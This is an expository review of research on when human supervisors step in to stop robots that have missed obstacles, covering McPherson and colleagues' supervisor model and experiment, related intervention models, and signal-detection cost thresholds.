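People may talk about what a robot knows without using ideas about its knowledge to predict what it will do. They may instead have learned that robots that slow down near an obstacle usually avoid it, and that robots that don't slow down usually hit it. Interviews can't settle how people make these predictions. In their first study, for example, Hilpert and colleagues asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which invites an answer about a mind.

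A supervisor can model a robot's mind, in the sense used here, without believing that robots have experiences. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) treats attributing a mental state to a robot as a matter of what the observer believes about it. A supervisor who thinks "it hasn't seen the box" may mean only that the box is missing from the robot's map. The dispute is over whether supervisors use such a belief to reach their judgement or judge directly from the robot's movement.

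Some of Baker and colleagues' own results support the simpler account. Their model that used only movement cues matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78). It did worse on desires and on the positions of the carts, even though it had 48 fitted weights for the carts alone. Its score for the carts is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.83), but the whole interval lies below the full model's, which starts at 0.86.

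Better evidence comes from scenes in which the movement stays the same and only the agent's view changes. In *POPKI*, Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed 84 people animations in which a block with eyes repeatedly approached one of two objects. In some animations it could see both, and in others an opaque barrier hid the second object from it. The barriers then disappeared, and the block went either to its usual object or to the other one. People found a change of object much more surprising if the block had been able to see both. If it had seen only one, its earlier choices were weak evidence of its preferences, and participants took that into account.

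An inverse-planning model that tracked what the block had seen matched people's surprise with a correlation of 0.85. A neural network that received the same visibility information, but kept no explicit record of what the block knew, reached only 0.38. The comparison counts against the idea that people respond to movement alone, but it doesn't rule out every account based on cues, because a better network might do well without such a record. The agents were also cartoon blocks whose vision never failed.

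The evidence is weaker for robots. Participants in Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment may have improved because they learned what the robot could see, but they could also have improved by simply expecting it to switch arms each time. The experimenter moved the ball back and forth between the baskets, so the robot alternated arms from trial to trial, and participants who expected this would have been right every time.

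A small change to the experiment could separate the two explanations. After five trials with the transparent curtain, the experimenter could remove the curtain and move the ball in full view. Participants who had concluded that the robot couldn't see through plastic should expect it to point to the ball. Those who had learned that it switches arms, or that it always points to the empty basket, would expect it to be wrong on some or all trials. A similar test for supervisors would use two robots that follow the same path towards a box, with the box in view of only one robot's camera. Supervisors who judge by movement alone would give the same answer for both robots.

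Jung (2026) raises a broader objection in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*. He argues that most social understanding doesn't come from working out hidden states, and that the meaning of a wave or a nod emerges from how the other party responds. This is persuasive for greetings but less so for missed detections, because whether the box is on the robot's map doesn't depend on anyone's response. Jung's criticism of the assumption that behaviour and its context contain everything a passive observer needs is more convincing. Until a robot reaches its last turning point, its path may contain no evidence of whether it has detected the box. A supervisor who can act on the scene could look for evidence by, for example, sliding the box sideways and watching whether the robot adjusts its course.

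Which account is right matters most when the robot changes, for example when engineers replace a cautious controller with one that turns later. A supervisor who has only learned where the robot usually turns will raise false alarms until they learn the new distance, while one who understands why it turns there could adjust after hearing about the change. However, checking a turn against the usual distance is quick, and a supervisor with half a second to act may not have time for anything else.

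## A model of when supervisors step in

A supervisor with half a second to act might ignore what the robot has seen and judge only whether it can still avoid an obstacle. McPherson and colleagues built a mathematical model of such a person, called the noisy idealized supervisor. The model predicts where along a robot's path someone will step in. It also suggests how a robot could drive so that its supervisor steps in only when the robot has failed to detect an obstacle.

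A robot under minimally invasive control starts evasive steering when $V$, the smallest gap that perfect steering would leave, falls to zero. In the model, the supervisor reasons in much the same way, but forecasts the gap with their own internal model, which gives a personal value $V_S$. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does gets a $V_S$ below the true $V$ and expects the robot to turn earlier than it needs to.

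Supervisors also want some room to spare. The model gives them a margin $\mu$, so their personal safe set consists of the states where $V_S$ is at least $\mu$. Because nobody judges distances perfectly, a random error $w$ shifts the threshold each time the supervisor checks the robot. They step in when

$$V_S(x) \le \mu + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The errors follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, so about two thirds of them fall within $\sigma$ of zero. McPherson and colleagues also assume that, apart from these random errors, the supervisor is cautious enough to step in before the robot leaves its true safe set.

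### Running the scene forward in the mind

Supervisors don't solve these equations. The model rests on research into intuitive physics, the everyday ability to predict how objects will move. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) propose that people do this by running an approximate simulation of the scene in their minds, much as a video game calculates what its objects will do next.

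In their first experiment, 13 people rated whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. A simulation that started from the exact position of every block matched the average ratings with a correlation of 0.64. When the researchers shifted the blocks slightly at random and gave the tower a light tap before each run, the correlation rose to 0.92. The noisy simulation also reproduced an illusion in which people rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it would have stayed up. The simulation made the same error because nearly every tower that differs slightly from that one would fall.

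In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, Smith and Vul (2013) asked 52 students to catch a ball on a screen with a paddle after the ball had disappeared behind a grey rectangle. The students caught 69 per cent of the balls on the shortest straight paths, but only 32 per cent on the longest paths with two bounces. To match these results, Smith and Vul had to add errors that built up as their model simulated the ball's path, because a blurred first impression of the ball's position and direction could not explain the results.

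Smith (2015), in *Principles underlying human physical prediction*, reprints that study alongside a pendulum experiment. People were good at catching a ball that came loose from the swinging pendulum, but the same people often drew its path incorrectly on paper. This suggests that researchers will learn more about supervisors' internal models by recording when supervisors step in than by asking them where they think the robot turns.

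These experiments used blocks and balls, however, which don't steer. A supervisor who judged safety as the model describes would have to imagine the best escape the robot could still make, and none of the experiments tested whether people do this. Supervisors may instead picture the robot continuing straight ahead and step in when the impact feels close. McPherson and colleagues state that they took inspiration from this research and did not set out to verify how people think.

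### Fitting the model to one person

McPherson and colleagues find a supervisor's personal safe set by repeatedly showing them a robot driving towards an obstacle and recording where they step in. McPherson compares this to seeing when people flinch in a game of chicken. The method uses only the robot's state when the supervisor steps in, not what the supervisor does next.

The researchers prepare a list of candidate internal models, each with a different maximum turn rate. For each candidate, they calculate the value $V$ at all $p$ points where the supervisor stepped in. The average of these values is the best estimate of the margin, and their spread is the best estimate of the noise:

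$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} V(x_j), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \big(V(x_j) - \hat\mu\big)^2$$

The method then keeps the candidate that makes the observed interventions most likely. Putting these estimates into the formula for the bell curve gives a likelihood proportional to $1/\hat\sigma^{\,p}$, so the method chooses the candidate with the smallest spread. This is the internal model under which the supervisor was most consistent.

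Take McPherson and colleagues' vehicle again (3 units per second, with a true maximum turn rate of 1 radian per second) and an obstacle of radius 1. If the vehicle is $d$ units short of drawing level with the obstacle's centre, on a line that passes $b$ units to one side of it, then turning away as sharply as possible leaves a gap of

$$V = \sqrt{d^2 + (R + b)^2} - R - 1$$

where $R$ is 3 divided by the turn rate. The table shows the values for four invented interventions under three candidate turn rates.

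| Where the supervisor stepped in | 1 radian per second | 0.75 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, $d$ = 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Head-on, $d$ = 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Half a unit off centre, $d$ = 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| One unit off centre, $d$ = 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average ($\hat\mu$) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation ($\hat\sigma$) | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.127 |

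The values agree best at 0.75 radians per second. That candidate makes the four interventions about 10 times as likely as the true turn rate does, and about 25 times as likely as the slowest candidate does. This supervisor acts as if the vehicle turned a quarter more slowly than it can, and wants about half a unit to spare. (The method picked the same turn rate for one of McPherson and colleagues' real participants.)

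When the vehicle approaches head-on, the fitted supervisor steps in at an average of 3.79 units from the obstacle's centre. A vehicle that has detected the obstacle doesn't turn until it is 2.65 units away, 0.38 seconds later. The supervisor will therefore rescue practically every vehicle that heads straight for an obstacle, including those that were about to turn.

The method needs interventions from varied approaches. If every approach were head-on, a slower candidate turn rate would bring the values closer together, and the method would favor slow turning whatever the supervisor believed. Even with varied approaches, a few interventions can't clearly separate a belief that the vehicle turns slowly from a wish for more room, since either makes a person step in early. The difference has little practical effect here, because the true turn rate with its larger margin of 0.76 would put the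 head-on intervention at 3.69 units instead of 3.79.

### Turning where the supervisor expects it

Once engineers know a supervisor's safe set, they can program the robot to begin evasive steering at the edge of that set instead of the edge of its own. McPherson and colleagues prove that an idealized supervisor, one who makes no random errors, will then never intervene unnecessarily.

A robot that has detected an obstacle starts its best evasive steering at the edge of the supervisor's safe set, which keeps it inside the set. A robot that leaves the set therefore can't have detected the obstacle. The supervisor steps in only when a robot leaves the set, so every intervention is for a robot that has missed an obstacle.

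The probability that a robot leaves the set after a detection is zero. If a robot does leave, the likelihood ratio of a miss to a detection is therefore infinite, and the supervisor can be certain of a miss however rare misses are.

The evidence also comes sooner than with the usual controller. If the example vehicle normally turns at 3.79 units, where its supervisor expects it to, then driving past that point shows that it has failed to detect the obstacle. It still has 0.38 seconds before the last point where it could turn in time, and 0.93 seconds before impact. An operator who could only steer the vehicle would now have a chance of saving it, though a slim one given human reaction times.

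This depends on the supervisor being cautious enough, because a vehicle can imitate one that turns more slowly but not one that turns faster. If a supervisor overestimated the vehicle's agility and wanted little clearance, a vehicle that waited until the edge of the supervisor's set to turn away would crash into obstacles it had detected. McPherson and colleagues therefore excluded participants whose fitted sets did not meet this condition.

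### What happens with real supervisors and robots

Real supervisors make random errors. If the robot turns exactly at $\mu$, the supervisor's threshold will be above that level about half the time, and they will step in before the robot turns. McPherson and colleagues propose turning earlier, at $\mu + 2\sigma$. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, the robot will then turn before the supervisor would step in more than 97 per cent of the time. The supervisor in the example is very consistent, so the vehicle would need to turn only 0.05 seconds earlier, compared with 0.28 seconds for a more erratic supervisor with a $\sigma$ of 0.3.

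The 97 per cent may be optimistic. In the model, the supervisor makes a new random error at every check, and a robot rounding an obstacle can stay close to the threshold for about a second. At two standard deviations, a single check has a 2.3 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, and four independent checks together have about a 9 per cent chance. The true figure is probably in between, because successive checks are unlikely to be independent. Smith found that people build on earlier evidence when they update their predictions.

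The noise may also depend on distance. In the paddle experiment, the spread of the students' answers for straight paths grew from 65 to 94 pixels as the hidden part of the path lengthened from 600 to 1,000 pixels. If a robot turns earlier, its supervisor has to judge from further away and may forecast less well. A $\sigma$ measured at the old turning point could then be too small for the new one.

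Turning earlier lengthens the robot's path, and in a narrow corridor the robot may be unable to pass the box with as much room as the supervisor wants. It must then either stop or alarm the supervisor.

Even a supervisor who made no random errors would raise false alarms if the researchers had fitted the wrong set. McPherson and colleagues' candidates differ only in turn rate, but a person might also misjudge the robot's speed or the obstacle's size. If the fitted set makes the robot turn later than the supervisor expects, the supervisor will raise false alarms again, whereas turning earlier only wastes some distance. A good fit can also go out of date, because a supervisor who watches robots turn early for a week may come to expect even more room.

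The idealized supervisor also watches every robot all the time. A real supervisor who is looking elsewhere when a robot leaves the set may step in too late. The inference is still correct, though, because a robot outside the set has failed to detect its obstacle no matter when the supervisor notices. Inattention therefore causes overlooked failures, not unnecessary interventions.

Faults outside perception are a bigger problem for the proof. A robot with a jammed steering motor leaves the set even though it has detected the obstacle, and a healthy robot that updates its steering too slowly may leave it too. A supervisor who sees a robot leave the set can therefore conclude only that something has gone wrong. In the proof, any intervention counts as a false positive if the robot had detected the obstacle, so this would include rescuing a robot with a jammed motor, even though it needed help.

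Exceptions like these also make the failure rate matter again. Suppose that 2 per cent of robots that detect the obstacle leave the set anyway. The likelihood ratio is then at most 50 instead of infinite. If robots miss one obstacle in five, the probability that a robot leaving the set has missed its obstacle is at most 93 per cent. If they miss one in a hundred, it is at most 34 per cent.

### A threshold on danger

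In the model, the supervisor steps in when the robot comes too close to the point of no return, however likely it is that the robot has failed to detect the obstacle. The model does not include the robot's failure rate, so it predicts the same intervention points for a robot that fails to detect one obstacle in five as for one that fails to detect one in a thousand, unless the supervisor's margin changes.

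A supervisor who has seen several crashes will probably want a larger margin, which the fitting method would register as a larger $\mu$. But the model can't predict how much larger, so a margin measured with one robot may not apply to a more reliable one. The fitting stage doesn't help, because its participants watch a robot heading for an obstacle and decide where to step in to avoid a crash. That measures how close they will let a robot get, not how they decide whether it has detected something.

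The research on intuitive physics suggests that supervisors may use more than a sense of danger. In the paddle experiment, students placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen, and more so when the ball was harder to predict. Smith and Vul could explain this only by assuming that students combined their mental simulation with a prior expectation that balls end up near the middle. Supervisors may similarly combine what they foresee with their knowledge of how often the robot fails. McPherson and colleagues' model includes the simulation but not a prior expectation.

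The two kinds of supervisor would differ when a robot turns late. Suppose the robot has just begun to swerve but is still closer to the obstacle than the supervisor likes. A supervisor who goes by danger alone should step in, but one who goes by the probability that the robot failed to detect the obstacle should hold back, because the swerve is strong evidence that the robot has detected it.

### Predicted actions and the effort of stepping in

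Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model interventions in a way that leaves room for such expectations. They developed their model for teaching robots from human corrections. In it, people compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if their own action is better by enough to justify the effort:

$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s, a')] - c\big)$$

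$Q(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, here the action the person would choose. The middle term is the average value of the robot's next action, weighted by how likely the person thinks each possible action is ($\hat\pi$). The constant $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the advantage exactly equals the effort. (The full model also averages over the different actions the person might choose.)

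Suppose a robot has reached the last point from which it can steer round a box. Going round has a value of 0 and a collision a value of −10, and the effort of stepping in is 1. A supervisor who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot will drive on expects an average value of −2 from it. Their own action is better by 2, or by 1 after subtracting the effort, so they step in with a probability of 84 per cent. If they think the chance is only 1 per cent, the probability falls to 18 per cent. Raising the effort from 1 to 3 has a similar effect on the supervisor of the less reliable robot, who would then step in with a probability of 16 per cent. (All these values are invented.)

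The failure rate can thus enter the model through the supervisor's prediction of what the robot will do. The type of obstacle also matters. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that people are more likely to stop a robot that is about to hit a glass jar than one about to hit a plastic jar. In McPherson and colleagues' model, only the size of the gap matters, so a supervisor with a fixed margin would let the robot get as close to a child as to a cardboard box of the same size before stepping in.

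Korkmaz and Bıyık also learn from the moments when people leave the robot alone. McPherson and colleagues' estimator discards this information, although a supervisor who lets a vehicle approach until the value falls to 0.6 probably has a lower threshold than that.

To test their model, Korkmaz and Bıyık asked ten people to watch a real robot arm try to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. The participants first watched three attempts and could then take over whenever they liked, which they did about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. The task is related to supervising a robot that misses obstacles, but differs in that the arm had not yet learned to insert the block.

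The model is weak in two areas where McPherson and colleagues' model is strong. It assumes that people predict the robot's actions accurately, so it can't represent a supervisor who is wrong about how sharply a vehicle turns. It also considers only the current situation, while real supervisors may watch for a moment to see whether the robot recovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that future versions could track the supervisor's belief about what the robot will do, updating it by Bayes' rule. In such a model, a supervisor who saw the robot begin to swerve could become less likely to step in, even while the robot was still getting closer to the box.

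## An experiment with robots that miss one obstacle in five

McPherson and colleagues tested their model with a computer game. Twelve people aged 18 to 29 watched simulated delivery vehicles cross a screen with obstacles and tried to save any vehicle that was about to crash. The vehicles failed to detect some of the obstacles. The researchers wanted to know whether vehicles that turn where their supervisor expects would cause fewer unnecessary interventions than those that turn at the last moment.

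### Driving, flinching, supervising

Each participant first drove a vehicle from the keyboard for one minute, with its full range of steering, to get some experience from which to form an internal model. Because the vehicle's speed never changes, they only had to learn how it turns in that short time.

The fitting stage came next and produced 440 interventions. The researchers considered turn rates from 0 to 3 radians per second. McPherson describes people in this stage as steering the vehicle away from a crash, whereas in the game that followed they removed the obstacle. Someone who has to steer must act sooner than someone who can remove the obstacle, so if his description is exact, the fitted sets may be a little too cautious for the game.

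In the game, vehicles carried packages back and forth across the screen among ten randomly placed obstacles. Whenever a vehicle approached an obstacle, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting and avoiding it. Otherwise it drove on as if nothing were there, and crashed unless the participant clicked on the obstacle in time to remove it.

### What the rules do

The screen didn't show what a vehicle had detected, so participants had to infer it from the vehicle's motion. Misses were random, so a vehicle might miss an obstacle on one trip and avoid it on the next. Participants therefore couldn't learn which obstacles a vehicle tended to miss, as an employee can learn that a certain robot overlooks cardboard. The researchers built in no faults other than missed detections, so participants didn't have to consider causes such as jammed steering.

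Participants lost as many points for a crash as they earned for a successful delivery, and half as many for clicking to remove an obstacle. A vehicle missed an average of two obstacles in ten encounters. Over those ten, a participant who never clicked would lose two deliveries' worth of points, and one who removed every obstacle would lose five. Removing only the two missed obstacles would lose one delivery's worth. To do better than never clicking, participants had to tell misses from detections.

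Whenever a participant removed an obstacle, a new one appeared elsewhere and could land in the path of another vehicle. This kept ten obstacles on the screen at all times, so participants could not clear it by paying for ten removals at the start.

Like real supervisors, participants got clearer feedback about misses than about false alarms. They saw every crash, but removing an obstacle lowered their score by the same amount whether or not the vehicle had detected it, so they could not tell from the score when they had raised a false alarm.

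### Three teams with the same sensors

Each participant supervised three teams of vehicles, which differed only in how they avoided the obstacles they had detected.

The Standard team turned at the edge of the true safe set. The Conservative team treated every obstacle as twice its real size, so it turned earlier. The Learned team turned at the edge of the participant's own fitted safe set. The researchers placed that edge at the participant's average threshold, without the extra margin for random errors recommended in their theory. Under their model, about half of the participant's usual interventions would therefore still come before a Learned vehicle turned.

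Three participants' fitted sets produced turns much like the Standard team's, and three produced turns much like the Conservative team's. The other five produced gradual turns that began early, unlike either team's.

Participants saw the teams in pairs and completed all three possible pairings, so each person played six trials and supervised each team twice. The researchers balanced the order and used six layouts of the task, matching every team with every layout equally often so that an easy layout could not favour one team. Having each person supervise every team matters in such a small study, because a nervous participant will click a lot whichever team is on the screen. After each pair, participants rated statements about both teams on a seven-point scale. The statements covered trust, perceived performance, interpretability, confidence, how fluently the team worked and which team they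 preferred.

### Fewer unnecessary interventions

McPherson and colleagues counted an intervention as unnecessary if every vehicle near the removed obstacle had detected and would have avoided it. The last column of the table shows how many of the 440 interventions from the earlier phase fell inside the safe set each team used.

| Team | Unnecessary interventions per trial | Relative to Standard (observed) | Relative to Standard (predicted) | Earlier interventions inside the safe set |
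|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% | 397 |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 220 |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% | 115 |

The choice of team significantly affected the number of unnecessary interventions (F(2,20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). Participants made significantly fewer with the Learned team than with the Standard team (p = 0.0328). If the two teams were equivalent, a difference this large would turn up only about 3 times in 100. Participants also made significantly fewer with the Conservative team than with the Standard team (p < 0.01). The difference between the Learned and Conservative teams was not significant.

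The predictions come from counting the interventions made while the vehicle was still inside the team's safe set. A vehicle that had detected the obstacle would not have turned by then, so a person who steps in this early would also stop vehicles that needed no help. Later than that, a vehicle that had detected the obstacle would already have turned away, and the person would have no reason to step in. Dividing the 115 interventions inside the Conservative set by the 397 inside the Standard set gives the predicted 29 per cent.

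The prediction for the Learned team is a weak test of the model. The figure of 220 is just half of 440, which follows from placing the edge of the set at each person's average threshold. The prediction for the Conservative team is a better test, because the 115 is a real count of where people stepped in. For that team, the model implies about 3.6 unnecessary interventions per trial, somewhat fewer than the 4.7 participants made. Perhaps people judge less precisely when they watch a whole team than when they watch one vehicle. McPherson suggests another cause, that the vehicles showed they were safe only at the point where the supervisor had to decide.

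The Standard team's figure of 397 means that in 90 per cent of cases, people stepped in before the last turning point, when a vehicle that had detected the obstacle could still have been driving straight at it. The vehicle's path did not yet show whether it had detected the obstacle, so people can't have based their decisions on that evidence. They were stepping in when the vehicle got closer than they were comfortable with, much as they do in the model, although at that stage the researchers had asked them only to prevent a crash.

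### Better judgement or fewer clicks?

A supervisor can always reduce unnecessary interventions by intervening less, so we also need to know how many failures participants overlooked to tell whether they judged the Learned and Conservative vehicles better. The researchers recorded collisions, which counted towards the score, but didn't report the number for each team in their results section.

Suppose, for example, that a trial has 50 encounters and the vehicles miss the obstacle in ten of them. With one team, a participant makes 12 unnecessary interventions and prevents nine of the ten crashes. With another team, they make only five unnecessary interventions. If they still prevent nine crashes, they are telling misses from detections more accurately. If they prevent only four, they may simply be intervening less often. Their score would still improve slightly, because the game penalizes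 a crash only twice as much as an intervention. With a real robot, a crash might do far more harm than two interventions, and the reduction in interventions would then not justify the extra crashes.

There is reason to think the improvement was real. A vehicle that has missed an obstacle drives the same way in every team, because the teams differ only in how they avoid obstacles they have detected. A participant who kept the same threshold for intervening would therefore catch the same misses with every team. They would make fewer unnecessary interventions with the teams that turn early, because those vehicles would turn before the participant became alarmed.

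The results fit this account reasonably well. If participants had relaxed when supervising the Conservative team, their unnecessary interventions should have fallen below the predicted 29 per cent of the Standard figure, but they stayed above it. This argument is indirect, though, because it relies on thresholds that people showed while watching a single vehicle. Participants could also have become more reluctant to intervene while something else caused extra clicks that offset the change. The collision counts would be much stronger evidence.

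McPherson and colleagues also report unnecessary interventions per trial rather than per encounter. Vehicles that take wide detours need longer for each delivery, so they may meet fewer obstacles in the same time and give the supervisor fewer chances to be wrong. If the Conservative vehicles had met a fifth fewer obstacles, that could have removed about a fifth of the unnecessary interventions, but it could hardly account for the 63 per cent drop. The researchers also recorded the number of completed trips, which would show how much of the drop came from fewer encounters.

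### Early turns or personal fit?

The Conservative team used no information about its supervisor. It was programmed only to treat obstacles as twice their size, yet it caused fewer unnecessary interventions on average than the team fitted to each person. The simplest explanation for the whole pattern is that turning earlier helps, and that it matters little whose expectations the vehicle meets.

The experiment is too small to show that the Learned and Conservative teams were equally good. The published averages and F value can be used to calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals, adjusted for the three comparisons. These put the Learned team at 0.4 to 10.1 fewer unnecessary interventions per trial than the Standard team, and the Conservative team at anywhere from 7.5 fewer to 2.2 more than the Learned team. The data are therefore consistent with personal fitting having either a modest advantage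 or a large disadvantage compared with the Conservative team.

McPherson and colleagues also argued for fitting on grounds of efficiency. For nine of eleven participants, the Learned vehicles took shorter detours than the Conservative ones, and the researchers expected people to prefer them for this reason. However, participants showed no statistically significant preference between the two teams (p = 0.8). The researchers attribute this to people caring more about how easily they could understand the vehicles than about the length of their paths. They also note that some participants' fitted sets resembled the Conservative one, so the two teams differed little for those people.

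This explanation is plausible, and the researchers could test it with their questionnaire, which included statements about interpretability, but the paper gives results only for trust and preference. The explanation would have more support if the ratings showed that participants found the Learned and Conservative teams equally easy to interpret, and both easier than the Standard team.

McPherson and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with a baseline clearly more cautious than any participant, in a game where efficiency counts for more. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), a dissertation by one of the study's co-authors, suggests assigning a penalty to each expected unnecessary intervention. Engineers could then calculate how early a vehicle should turn, weighing false alarms against longer paths. On that view, the Learned and Conservative teams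 make different trade-offs between the two, and participants may have been indifferent because the Learned team saved distance while the Conservative team saved clicks.

Neither proposal would isolate the effect of personal fitting. A cleaner test would give each participant two teams, one using their own fitted set and one using a stranger's. Averaged across all participants, both kinds of team would turn equally early. If people made fewer unnecessary interventions with their own set, the fit itself must have helped.

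Fitting would be most useful for people whom a general rule doesn't suit. For two of the eleven participants, the Learned vehicles' detours were no shorter than the Conservative ones, so doubling the size of the obstacles may not have given those two all the room they wanted. The experiment didn't include vehicles with the extra margin for random errors, which might also have done much better. According to the model, that margin would have reduced unnecessary interventions to well under one per trial but made the detours even longer.

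### Eleven people and one failure rate

The paper lists twelve participants, but its analysis covers eleven. The degrees of freedom in the statistics for unnecessary interventions match eleven people, and the descriptions of the fitted sets add up to eleven. The averages in the table fit 22 trials per team (eleven people supervising each team twice), and the Learned team's average of 7.31 could not come from 24 trials. The comparison of trust ratings seems to include only ten people.

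McPherson and colleagues don't say what happened to the twelfth person, but their rule against fitted sets that would make the vehicles turn too late could explain the absence. The paper states this rule backwards, requiring the fitted safe set to contain the Standard one, but the surrounding argument makes the intention clear. The rule excludes the most worrying supervisors, those who overestimate what the vehicle can do and intervene too late to save it. The findings therefore apply to people who are already cautious enough.

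The questionnaire showed no significant increase in trust with the Learned team over the Standard team (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). This result is inconclusive, because with ten people only a large effect would have been likely to reach significance. McPherson and colleagues also treat a fall in unnecessary interventions as a sign of greater trust, and these interventions did fall. But the ratings are the better measure of trust here, since a supervisor who doubts a vehicle's reliability may still leave it alone if it has already turned away.

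The vehicles missed one obstacle in five throughout the experiment, so it can't show whether participants took this rate into account. A participant who weighed the probability of a miss and one who reacted only to distance could have produced the same results. To distinguish them, the researchers would have needed a second set of trials in which the vehicles drove identically but missed, for example, one obstacle in fifty. The paper also doesn't say whether participants knew the rate in advance or had to learn it during play.

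The obstacles in the experiment also stood still. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* noted in 2019 that the supervisor's safe set deals with static obstacles, while people on the road respond to one another. A supervisor watching a robot approach a pedestrian has to predict both their paths, and a late turn by the robot may be harmless if the pedestrian is about to step aside.

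### Since 2018

No published replication of the experiment seems to exist. Scobee and McPherson each devote a dissertation chapter to it, but they report the same participants and numbers.

Scobee raises two difficulties with using fitted safe sets outside the laboratory. One is that the method learns a person's limits only from moments when that person thinks a robot is in danger. Researchers can stage hundreds of near-crashes in a game, but a company could hardly do the same with delivery robots in a crowded corridor.

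The other difficulty is that people's limits may change. As supervisors get to know a robot, they might be content to let it get closer to obstacles. A robot that uses their old safe set would never detect this change, because it always turns before reaching the old limit and so gives its supervisor no chance to reveal a new one. It would keep taking longer detours than its supervisor needs.

In a more recent study of different failures in a richer setting, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded about 2,000 attempts by a simulated robot arm and could calculate how good each action was. People's corrections were better than the arm's own actions only 52 to 70 per cent of the time. The other interventions may still have been necessary, because a person can be right to take over and then steer badly. But the result does suggest that McPherson and colleagues' participants were not unusual in stepping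 in when it didn't help.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports a study in which a physical robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, explored an outdoor area. Its supervisors had a map, received alerts, and could set waypoints to get the robot out of trouble. At the same time, they checked the objects the robot had detected against camera images, accepting or rejecting each one. This check gave them direct access to the robot's perception, which the vehicles in McPherson and colleagues' game did not offer. The check can reveal that the robot has mistaken a bin for a person, but not that it has missed an object, because supervisors review only what the robot has detected.

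In the same study, the researchers let the robot run without human help before recruiting anyone, to see where its software had trouble. A physical version of McPherson and colleagues' experiment would need this step too. If the researchers had also compared the robot's log of detections with the obstacles actually present, they would have known which interventions were unnecessary, as experimenters using a simulation do.

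## How failure rates and costs should change the judgement

The vehicles in McPherson and colleagues' game missed one obstacle in five, and players lost twice as many points for a crash as for an intervention. Real robots usually fail less often and have more serious crashes. The lower failure rate means a supervisor should want more evidence before stepping in, but the more serious crashes mean they should want less.

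### When stepping in pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot has missed the obstacle, given everything the supervisor has seen so far. An intervention costs $K$ and a crash costs $C$. A supervisor who steps in pays $K$ whatever the robot had detected. One who leaves the robot alone pays $C$ if it has missed the obstacle and nothing if it hasn't, which averages out at $pC$. Stepping in is therefore cheaper when

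$$p > \frac{K}{C}$$

In the game, this threshold is one half. Combining it with the rule for multiplying odds shows how strong the evidence from the robot's motion has to be. If $f$ is the failure rate, the supervisor should step in when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{K}{C-K} \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Failure rate | Ratio needed if a crash costs 2 interventions | Ratio needed if a crash costs 10 interventions |
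|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 11 |

In the invented example of the delivery robot, driving straight on at a metre and a half from the box had a likelihood ratio of 9.8. If a crash is as bad as two interventions, that evidence justifies stopping a robot that misses one box in five, but not one that misses one in twenty. If a crash is as bad as ten interventions, it justifies stopping both, but is not quite enough to justify stopping a robot that misses one in a hundred.

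The 0.44 threshold in the table is below 1, the likelihood ratio of motion that carries no information. Clearing the robot's path is therefore better than waiting to see how it moves, because a 20 per cent chance of losing ten is worse than a certain loss of one.

The rule assumes that the supervisor must decide immediately. A supervisor who still has time can wait for better evidence, so the rule strictly applies only at the last moment when an intervention would work. It also assumes that interventions always work. If they prevent only half of the crashes, the threshold doubles to $2K/C$, and in a game with McPherson and colleagues' scoring, stepping in would never raise the supervisor's expected score. The rule further assumes that the robot avoids everything it detects, that the supervisor knows the failure rate and both costs, and that watching has no cost.

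Before a Standard vehicle reaches its last turning point, the probability of a miss is still 20 per cent, so a click gives up half the value of a delivery to save, on average, only a fifth of it. In the fitting stage, people usually stepped in that early, and so lost points on average.

### How many failures an ideal supervisor catches

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, can be used to calculate how many errors these thresholds produce. Suppose that a single number summarises everything the supervisor sees in an encounter, and that it measures the strength of the evidence that the robot has missed the obstacle. If the robot has detected the obstacle, this number follows a bell curve across encounters, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the robot has missed it, the curve has the same shape but its mean is $d'$ (pronounced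 "d prime").

The distance $d'$ is the supervisor's sensitivity. At 0, the two cases look identical. At 2, a supervisor would judge 84 per cent of encounters correctly if misses and detections were equally common and both errors equally bad. The criterion is the strength of evidence above which the supervisor steps in. For a required likelihood ratio $L$, the best criterion is

$$x_c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln L}{d'}$$

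With a $d'$ of 2 and a required ratio of 4, the criterion is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The evidence exceeds this criterion in 62 per cent of encounters where the robot has missed the obstacle and in 4.5 per cent of those where it has detected the obstacle. The table gives the results for all three failure rates when a crash is twice as bad as an intervention.

| Failure rate | Criterion | Missed detections caught | Overlooked failures per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary interventions per 1,000 encounters |
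|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 76 | 36 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 9 | 0.5 |

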